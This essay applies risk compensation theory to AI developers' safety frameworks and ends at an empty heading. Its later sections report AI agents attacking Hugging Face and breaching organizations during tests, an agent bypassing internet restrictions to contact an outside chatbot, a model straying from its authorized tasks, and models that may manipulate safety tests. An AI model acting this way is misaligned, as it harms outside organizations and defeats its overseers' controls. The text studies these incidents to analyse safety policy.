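The models differ on what firms with room to speed up do when safety improves. In the example with two careful firms, they speed up until the risk is back where it was. Gan's racing labs also speed up, but this cancels only about a third of the safety gain or less. Fudenberg and Koh's firms may stop racing. An outsider who saw a lab move more computing power into capability research after a safety discovery couldn't tell these cases apart, because Gan's racing labs and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms both speed up. They differ in whether the new system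 is more dangerous than the old one would have been.

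## Whether AI developers hold to a target level of risk

In the models of rivalry, a developer's level of risk depends on its own payoffs and its rivals' choices. If AI companies instead had a target level of risk, as Wilde thinks drivers do, they would eventually take enough extra risk to cancel out any safety gain (an offset share of 1), whatever their profits or rivals.

### Wilde's loop

Drivers who think the road is safer than their target level of risk drive faster or more often. Their driving produces that year's accidents, and news of those accidents changes how dangerous the surviving drivers think the road is. They then compare that danger with their target again.

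Suppose drivers accept 100 accidents a year, and better brakes would cut the number to 60 if everyone drove as before. Each year drivers hear last year's number and change their driving enough to close half the gap to 100:

| Year after the brakes arrive | Accidents | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 95 | 0.88 |

As with the lags in Trammell's model, an early count would not show the offsetting. The loop also corrects excessive caution. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde cites Sweden and Iceland, where serious accidents fell sharply after the countries switched from driving on the left to the right. Drivers had overestimated the danger, and once they learned this, accident rates returned to their earlier trend.

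Wilde says risk can stay off target only when people consistently misjudge the danger. In the example, drivers who heard about only half of all accidents would settle at 200 a year, twice the number they accept. An AI company that underestimates the danger of its systems could likewise keep to a steady target and still run far more risk than it intends.

To refute the theory, a researcher would have to show that accidents stayed down for years after a safety measure although people's target level of risk had not changed. Nobody observes the target directly, so it is hard to show that it stayed the same. Wilde says it depends on the advantages and disadvantages of cautious and risky behaviour, so it can move whenever these change. For example, he claims that the traffic accident rate per head has not trended downward over the century if one allows for periods of high unemployment, when he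 thinks people accept less risk. He may be right about unemployment, but if a fall in the target can explain any fall in accidents, no accident figures can count against the theory.

Another problem is that safety devices may change a target that depends on costs and benefits. Wilde's target is the level of risk at which people think they get the most out of driving, and Peltzman's driver chooses the same level. Better brakes change what a driver gains from each bit of extra risk, so they may also change which level is best. In the two examples of Peltzman's model, one driver kept his risk at 0.5 in a car twice as safe, while the other let it fall to 0.375. Wilde therefore also has to assume that safety devices don't change the target.

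Even researchers sympathetic to the theory have found it hard to test. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, had 70 people drive twice in a simulator. In one drive the cars ahead moved faster, which left less time to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. People hit other cars less often in this more dangerous condition, so they had more than made up for the added danger. Hoyes and colleagues call this the clearest support for the theory so far, but they concede that the theory allows people's first response to be too strong, too weak or exactly right, so any short-term result would have fitted it. Their drivers also went faster and followed the car in front more closely when the danger was higher, which is the opposite of compensating. They also had less reason to overtake when the cars ahead were faster.

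### Munich taxis and American road deaths

In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning when the driver brakes hard. Random assignment made this a better test than a study of private cars, since cautious people may be more likely to buy cars with anti-lock brakes. The two groups crashed about equally often. Wilde counts this as support for his theory and reports that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more carelessly than those without them.

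Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), thinks instead that the brakes reduced harm overall. The two groups had different kinds of crashes, and the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. Wilde has stated that the accidents were equally severe in both groups. Because the offset share measures harm rather than the number of crashes, it is about 1 on Wilde's account and lower on Evans's. The experiment may also have been too small to show which is right. An earlier study had predicted only 10 to 15 per cent fewer severe crashes if every German car had the brakes, and an experiment with a single taxi fleet could easily fail to detect a gain of that size.

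Equal crash rates can also arise without any compensation. In data from five American states, Evans estimated that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. If a group of cars without these brakes had 10 crashes of each kind, the same group with them would have 6.8 and 13, or 19.8 in total instead of 20. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, so the total could stay the same even if the owners of the new brakes drove as before. Some of the Munich result probably came from changed behaviour, given the reports of careless driving, but the crash totals alone can't show how much.

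Wilde had argued that US road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth of their 1927 level. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, attacked the theory in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* (1998). They replied that deaths per head fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18 per cent after that, leaving the rate about 39 per cent below its 1966 level. Both claims can be true, since a rate that rises for decades and then falls may show no overall trend. But a thirty-year fall is difficult to explain as a delay in the feedback loop. Wilde would have to say that Americans had come to accept much less risk, and he would need evidence for this other than the fall itself.

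O'Neill and Williams also doubt that the loop could work. A thermostat signals a furnace, but drivers get no signal when the national death rate drops below its target, and O'Neill and Williams ask sarcastically whether enough motorists study the accident statistics each year. Drivers do learn something from near misses and from crashes among people they know, but it would be a strange coincidence if these scattered impressions kept deaths per head constant while people drove more every year. O'Neill and Williams accept that drivers may go faster with better brakes or headlights. They reject only the claim that this returns the death rate to an earlier level, and the American figures support them.

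### Thresholds in place of accident counts

The weaker evidence for homeostasis among drivers doesn't rule it out for companies, which, unlike drivers, write down some of their limits. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks are the most obvious candidate for a target level of risk because they link a model's abilities to the protection it needs.

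Under its earlier versions, Anthropic sorted protection into AI Safety Levels. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI rules, summarizes the scheme: the company's current models needed the safeguards of level 2, and models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or doing AI research autonomously, needed those of level 3 (ASL-3). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and has four thresholds, each with two sets of measures:

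| Ability or use that crosses the threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Filters, vetted access and security at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
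| Helping expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much better protection against theft of the model |
| Having the access and the skill to carry out sabotage | Reports on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
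| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, outside review | A strong argument covering users, thieves, the company's own staff and the AI systems themselves |

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

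A target level of risk combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. OpenAI defines the severity but gives no acceptable probability, and Anthropic's recommendations depend on whether a catastrophe becomes "significantly" more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Two people could therefore read the same rule and accept very different risks. The frameworks mostly prescribe protections rather than set a level of risk, and they leave the resulting danger to judgment.

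### How a safeguard becomes permission

A rule of the form "this ability, then these safeguards" forbids a release until the safeguards exist, and so it allows the release once they do. Suppose a company may not release a model that it expects to cause more than 10 units of harm. It has a modest model and a stronger one, and its engineers develop a filter that prevents three quarters of the harm from either:

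| Model | Expected harm with the old filter | Expected harm with the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 8 | 2 |
| Stronger | 40 | 10 |

With the old filter, the company can release only the modest model, and harm is 8. The new filter allows it to release the stronger model instead, and harm rises to 10. Harm would have fallen to 2 if the company had kept the modest model with the new filter, so the offset share is 8/6, or 1.33. The safety gain backfired even though the company followed its rule exactly.

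The rule is still worth having, because a company without it might have released the stronger model immediately, and harm would have been 40 until the new filter arrived. That company's offset share would be 0, because it had never held anything back. The more careful company has a higher offset share and does less harm, as does a developer that pays for more of the harm it causes.

This rule only sets a ceiling. Nothing in it pushes the company toward 10 units, so a company without a stronger model would stay at 2. Unlike a thermostat, which can heat as well as cool, a safety framework only limits risk, so the upward push has to come from customers, investors or rivals. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra until a version could meet its safety criteria, and later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both decisions are consistent with a ceiling, but they don't show that OpenAI was aiming for any particular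 level of danger.

Real frameworks limit total harm less tightly than the rule in the example. If the stronger model attracts twice as many users behind the same filter, harm rises from 10 to 20, but the company may still have every safeguard its framework requires. Danger can also grow between thresholds, because the same requirement covers a model that has just become able to help a novice with known weapons and a much more capable one that can't yet help experts with new ones.

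Even when a model crosses a capability threshold, the required protection may change little. Under Anthropic's own plan, protection for models that could help create new biological weapons only has to be as strong as protection for models that could help make known ones, though it must cover more uses. With equally strong protection, a model is more dangerous if it could help create a far deadlier weapon. Anthropic may well do more than its plan requires, and its recommendation for the whole industry is stricter. But the plan's minimum requirements let risk rise with capability, which a company that held to a fixed target level of risk could not allow.

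### Changes to the limits in 2026

Anthropic made its largest change in version 3.0, which removed its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now commits only to the measures in its own plan and says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

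The company's reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, it argues, those with the weakest protection determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Suppose three companies each cause 10 units of expected harm, and two of them would each cause 6 more without the third's safety research. If the third company pauses and its research stops, its own 10 units disappear, but the others rise to 16 each, so the total goes from 30 to 32. If the research prevented only 4 units at each of the other two, the total would fall to 28. The argument depends on how much the research reduces harm from rivals and how much of it would stop in a pause, which outsiders can hardly measure. A company also has an interest in believing that its own progress makes the world safer.

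In Wilde's loop, news of accidents changes people's behaviour while their target level of risk stays the same. Anthropic changed the commitment itself, and not because of an accident. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Wilde could answer that rivalry had made caution a greater disadvantage and so moved the target, much as he thinks unemployment does. That is plausible, but it gives up the prediction that made his theory useful. If competition can move the target, the theory can predict little about what a company will do with a safety gain.

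Anthropic's old pledge may never have been its real limit. GovAI would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make commitments they would not keep. If Anthropic would have broken its pledge under pressure, dropping it in February 2026 changed the written policy more than the risk. But in November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though the pledge was gone. A company can be stricter or laxer than its published rules, so outsiders can't infer its target level of risk from them.

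The thresholds have moved too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and two of the four thresholds differ from those of February:

- *New chemical and biological weapons.* In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In July, it had to be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, but damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough.
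- *Automated research.* In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the pace of 2018 to 2024 into one. In July, it had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or else AI progress had to reach double its normal pace, plausibly because of automation.

Between February and July, the weapons threshold became stricter in one way and looser in another. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team but can't replace its leading specialist may have crossed the February threshold but not the July one. A model that can replace the specialist only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 may have crossed the July threshold but not the February one.

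In the July wording of the automated research threshold, the normal pace means both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. Suppose the effective scale of AI training grew fivefold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and ninefold a year in the fastest stretch without much AI help. Two years of progress in one would then mean 25-fold growth under the February wording and 81-fold growth under the July wording. These figures are invented, apart from the ninefold growth, which Anthropic uses to explain its arithmetic. If the fastest stretch was at least as fast as the average, the new baseline is at least as high as the old one, so this part of the threshold probably became harder to reach. But Anthropic excluded AI's own contribution to progress, which keeps the baseline from rising as AI speeds up research. The July wording is also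 more precise, and a company may change a rule because it has learned how to measure something.

The changes didn't all go in one direction, as Anthropic also tightened one goal as it made progress. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for safety work that the company calls ambitious but not binding, and Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it has missed it. In a 2 April 2026 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them.

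### Limits that depend on rivals

Both companies' rules also depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations.

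OpenAI's clause loosens a rule when a rival is careless, and Anthropic's tightens one when rivals are careful, so each company's limit depends on how the others behave. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's two patterns, in which firms hold back as long as their rivals do and race if their rivals race. A safety gain could therefore make a limit stricter. If a cheap new safeguard let every developer meet Anthropic's recommendations, and Anthropic could verify this, its own conditional commitments would start to apply. Wilde's theory doesn't account for this, because it predicts that drivers take more risks when a road is made safer.

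### "Very low" and "low"

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It rated overall alignment risk as "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in the card for the later Opus 5.5. Alignment risk here means the risk that a model causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Taken at face value, these ratings mean the company accepted more risk with the later model. If "very low" had been its target, it would have held Opus 5.5 back until better safeguards restored the old rating.

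The two ratings cover the same risk but are not directly comparable. Under its policy, Anthropic judges this risk from a model's abilities, its tendencies, the monitoring of its behaviour and the evidence for all of these. The rating would rise if a model were more capable of sabotage, but it would also rise if the model were no more dangerous and the evidence about it were weaker. Anthropic says that a developer can at first rely mainly on arguing that its model can't commit serious sabotage. Once that argument fails, the developer must show that the model isn't inclined to, which is harder because models may notice and manipulate tests. A move from "very low" to "low" could therefore partly reflect less confidence that the model is safe.

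The ratings also cover unknown ranges of probability. Suppose "very low" means a chance below 1 in 1,000 and "low" means a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The change from "very low" to "low" could then be a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000, or from 0.01 to 9 in 1,000. A rating of one model also doesn't account for how many other models are in use at the same time. The ratings are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't require "very low" risk before a release, but weak evidence of how much the danger grew.

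### A limit that moves

The published rules constrain both companies. But a company with a target level of risk should return to that level after each change, and nothing in the 2026 record shows this. Anthropic's limit depends on its rivals, the wording of the limit has changed within months, and the company's plan permits more risk as models improve. The rules are best described as a moving upper limit on risk.

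If a company's limit moves, an offset share of 1 would be a coincidence. In the two-model example, the share was 1.33 when the limit stayed at 10. If the company had lowered its limit to 6 while it developed the filter, it could not have released the stronger model, and the share would have been 0. If it had raised the limit to 12 and released a slightly stronger model that caused exactly that much harm, the share would have been 1.67. To predict how a company will use a safety gain, an outsider needs to know what the company was holding back, whether the new safeguard satisfies the rule that held it back, and whether that rule is about to change.

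A company's leaders could still have an unwritten target, and the November delay is consistent with one. Outsiders could test for it if companies reported their risk in the same way for several years. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps govern the company, has been able to request external review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. If the reported risk kept returning to the same level while both models and safeguards improved greatly, the evidence that Wilde's theory applies to AI companies would be much stronger than it is now. For this test to work, the reports would have to define their ratings well enough for readers to tell whether the risk had stayed the same or only the wording had.

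## Learning from near misses when a catastrophe has not happened

Wilde's feedback loop depends on news of accidents, but an AI catastrophe may come without warning. Until one happens, the number of catastrophes is zero whether the danger is small or large, and people may treat that as a reason to take more risk.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 10 per cent, so its best estimate is 6 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe would occur 90 per cent of the time if the true chance were 2 per cent, and 59 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent. After five such years, the company should think the lower figure about 60 per cent likely, and its estimate should fall only to 5.2 per cent. If it assumes the chance is 2 per cent, it underestimates the risk by more than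 half.

A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but didn't, because of luck. Suppose that half of all dangerous events end in catastrophe and the other half are near misses, and that the yearly chance of a near miss is 2 per cent if the danger is low and 10 per cent if it is high. A company that considers low and high danger equally likely would put that chance at 6 per cent. If it sees a near miss in the first year, it should raise its estimate to 8.7 per cent, even though nobody got hurt.

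### How people read a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often treat a near miss as good news. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one who failed.

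Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, described in their online supplement, all participants saw the same data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Staff at an AI company might likewise take more risks even if the figure in their risk report stayed the same.

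Both experts and the public can mistakenly take fewer precautions after a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to Newswise, people in both groups who had had a near miss with a flood bought less insurance than the others, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane if they had escaped harm by luck before.

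A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss, because the system seems to have coped. When people instead see a disaster that almost happened, she calls the near miss "vulnerable", and they are more likely to take precautions. Visible harm encourages the second view. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions against a hurricane than people who read about one with obvious damage or about none at all. The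 groups were equally tolerant of risk, but those who read about the harmless near miss were more optimistic.

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain, but other research supports the general pattern. In three experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants who happened to guess the first coin tosses correctly made riskier bets on later tosses. In *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, residents of the US Gulf Coast put their chance of storm damage and injury at about 9 per cent in quiet periods and at 13 to 16 per cent when cyclones were active.

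Results differ when the threat is punishment. *Near-Miss Deterrence* reports two experiments with 2,049 participants in which people who had cheated and narrowly escaped punishment cheated less afterwards. They presumably felt that somebody had almost caught them, which makes this a "vulnerable" near miss in Dillon's sense. This suggests an AI company may react more strongly to a close call with a regulator than to one with its own system.

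### How organizations get used to danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its seven crew members. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. The joints held each time, and the engineers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*. She found that people followed their procedures, but their idea of what was normal shifted a little after each successful flight. She did not find that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

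NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 because foam debris struck it at launch. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam debris had also struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches. Peter Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Columbia flew during a period with few near-miss reports.

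Airlines have a much better safety record, but they too learn selectively. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, the study found that airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognized category known to have caused accidents. Southwest Flight 1455 is one example of what airlines may overlook. In 2000, its pilots used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, and the plane ran off a short runway in Burbank, California, and stopped near a petrol station.

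Taking seriously only the near misses that resemble past accidents would be dangerous in AI. The worst kinds of harm have not happened yet, so developers would ignore the near misses that could alert them to new ones.

Counting near misses doesn't settle how dangerous a system is either. Georgetown University cites a month of data from four American airports, where equipment recorded how often two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision:

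| Airport | Close calls | Interactions between aircraft | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most close calls but a lower rate than Minneapolis or Memphis. (The university's article says that Atlanta's close calls were 31 per cent more frequent than Minneapolis's, which these figures don't support.) Even the rate is ambiguous, since controllers at a busy airport may be more skilful and able to keep aircraft close together safely. An AI company that reports more incidents than its rivals may have riskier systems, more systems in use or better monitoring.

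Outsiders rarely get the data for such a comparison. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) points out that public lists of AI incidents rely mainly on press reports, and he wants companies to report near misses as well.

### Does safety work only postpone the disaster?

Near misses also matter to a philosophical argument against AI safety work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They think AI may be in the same position, and their argument has four premises:

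- An AI failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and hope readers will work out which premise to give up.

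The argument doesn't depend on risk compensation. The climber doesn't take more risk because of the chalk, since she was always going to climb as far as she could. AI becomes more powerful over time, and safety work delays the first failure until it would be more dangerous. Compensation would make things worse, however, and the three philosophers mention one way it could arise. If AI seems safe, it attracts more money, which speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

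Whether the conclusion follows depends on what happens after the first failure. Suppose a failure in year 1 does 1 unit of harm, a failure in year 2 does 2 units, and so on for twenty years. Safety measures cut the chance of a failure from 20 to 10 per cent a year:

| | 20% chance of failure a year | 10% chance of failure a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the first failure ends AI development | 4.7 | 6.4 |
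| Expected harm if development carries on after every failure | 42 | 21 |

Safety measures raise expected harm by about a third if the first failure ends the climb, but halve it if nobody reacts to failures. The climber's fall ends her climb, but a failure that killed 10,000 people would not automatically end AI development. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but saving it is clearly right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that people can't be certain the later disasters will happen, and that an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them. This is a fair reply, but it means their argument works only if people learn from the first disaster.

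If people can learn from a disaster, they may also learn from incidents that fall far below 10,000 deaths, such as an intrusion that does limited damage or a test in which a model misbehaves. Developers who take these incidents seriously might prevent the first real failure, which would make the first premise false. *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture* (Johnson, 2013) describes how the many rocket and satellite failures of the 1950s and 1960s led engineers to develop ways of making later rockets and satellites more reliable.

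Cappelen and colleagues consider another argument from learning, that a worse first failure teaches more than a mild one, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse for the same reason. This doesn't meet the objection, which is that the first fall changes the later climbs. They also argue, more convincingly, that fallible people and institutions have to apply the lessons, perhaps too slowly to keep up with AI, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction.

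The experiments on near misses support part of that pessimism, since people learn little from small failures that they count as successes. But developers can choose safeguards that still let them learn from failures. A monitor that blocks and records an attempted break-in prevents the harm and still shows that the system tried. The argument is also weaker against measures that limit damage. Its proponents concede that handles fixed to the rock face might be a great idea even if they let the climber go higher, because she could grab them as she fell.

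### What the companies did after the incidents of 2026

In 2026 two companies received a warning of this kind. Risk compensation theory predicts that people become more careful when a danger turns out to be greater than they thought, and bolder when it seems smaller.

In July, an attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured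 tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those tests dated back to April, about three months before the public record showed any sign of trouble.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

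On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest training run, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This pause was much broader than August's, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

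OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use less than eight weeks after the September pause, so it had probably resumed at least some of the suspended work by then. Anthropic became cautious again on 30 November, when it announced that it was delaying its next model.

Both companies moved in the direction that risk compensation predicts. OpenAI also did not become used to incidents as NASA's engineers became used to damaged seals, because it responded to September's incident with a wider pause than July's. The near-miss experiments help to explain this. The July attack affected a real company and became public, so few people could see it as proof that the system coped.

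However, the caution mostly concerned training and testing, and releases continued. On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing Astra two days later, limiting its most powerful hacking features to a small group. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Safeguards would have to stop about 78 per cent of such attacks just to bring Astra down to Sol's rate.

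The pauses also don't show how the companies use safety gains, because an incident reveals danger without adding protection. The August restart is closer to offsetting because OpenAI had tightened its controls on work with Astra, but a company that repaired a faulty test and returned to its old plan would have behaved the same way.

### Other reasons to pause

Fear of harm could explain the pauses, but so could pressure from regulators. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of both companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so they may have wanted to look careful throughout the summer. A Senate inquiry into the attack began only in September, too late to explain the August pauses but early enough to influence the later one. The White House mostly pushed against slowing down. President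 Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Customers are a weaker explanation, at least for OpenAI. Its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion at the end of September, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), up from a reported $40 billion or more in mid-August. The figures are uncertain, but they don't suggest that buyers were leaving.

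Investors could have pushed developers toward either caution or speed. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026). Another attack by its agents might have ruined the deal, but so might slower growth. Anthropic's November delay came after its share sale, so a wish to reassure buyers before the sale can't explain it.

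Staff pressure competes less with fear of harm as an explanation, because employees who threaten to leave when they think a model is dangerous are one way perceived danger changes what a company does. The Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September, after the August pauses, but colleagues may have shared his worries earlier.

The best evidence that OpenAI feared its own systems is that it stopped a training run in September, apparently before the incident became public. This isn't conclusive, because the company was already under investigation and could expect the incident to come out. The Associated Press also gave a different reason for the wider pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linking it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A company that had angered the government this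 way would have good reason to stop even if it thought the danger to the public was small.

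## Trading protection for production inside an AI company

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious and then resumed much of the work they had suspended. This fits Reason's account, in which organizations drift toward production in quiet years and back toward protection after an accident. A new defence can also start the drift toward production. An organization that spends too much on protection for its output goes bankrupt, while one that spends too little has a catastrophe.

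### Drift without a decision

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, traced this drift to the pressures of everyday work in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People can do a job in many ways, within three limits. If the work costs too much, the firm fails. If it takes too much effort, the staff can't keep up. If it is too careless, there is an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid the first limit, and staff find easier methods to avoid the second. Both push the work toward the third, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it.

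One of Rasmussen's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people who scheduled the crossings, loaded the cars and lowered the bow to reach the ramp each made choices that suited their own job, and none of them could see how little safety margin the others had left.

Rasmussen thought drift especially likely where several safeguards back each other up, since weakening one of them does no visible harm. Suppose three teams at an AI company each run a check on dangerous requests. Each check misses 10 per cent of them, independently of the others. The company adds a fourth check that is equally good, and the three teams then loosen their own checks to annoy fewer customers:

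| Checks | Dangerous requests that pass every check, per 10,000 | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each missing 10% | 10 | |
| Four, each missing 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Four, one of them loosened to miss 20% | 2 | 0.11 |
| Four, three of them loosened to miss 20% | 8 | 0.78 |
| Four, three of them loosened to miss 30% | 27 | 2.9 |

A team that considers only its own check would expect the number to rise from 1 to 2. That is still a fifth of the old figure, so the team could reasonably call the change harmless. When all three teams reason this way, most of the safety gain disappears.

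Peltzman's driver chooses to take more risk because he gets something in return. In this example, nobody chose 8, and a manager who saw that figure might have refused it. Unlike a driver, a company can also move resources from safety to production, for example by assigning an engineer to build a feature instead of checking one. Peltzman's driver adjusts after he learns what the device does and then stops, but drift continues for as long as the pressure lasts and nothing goes wrong.

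### Lamps and radar

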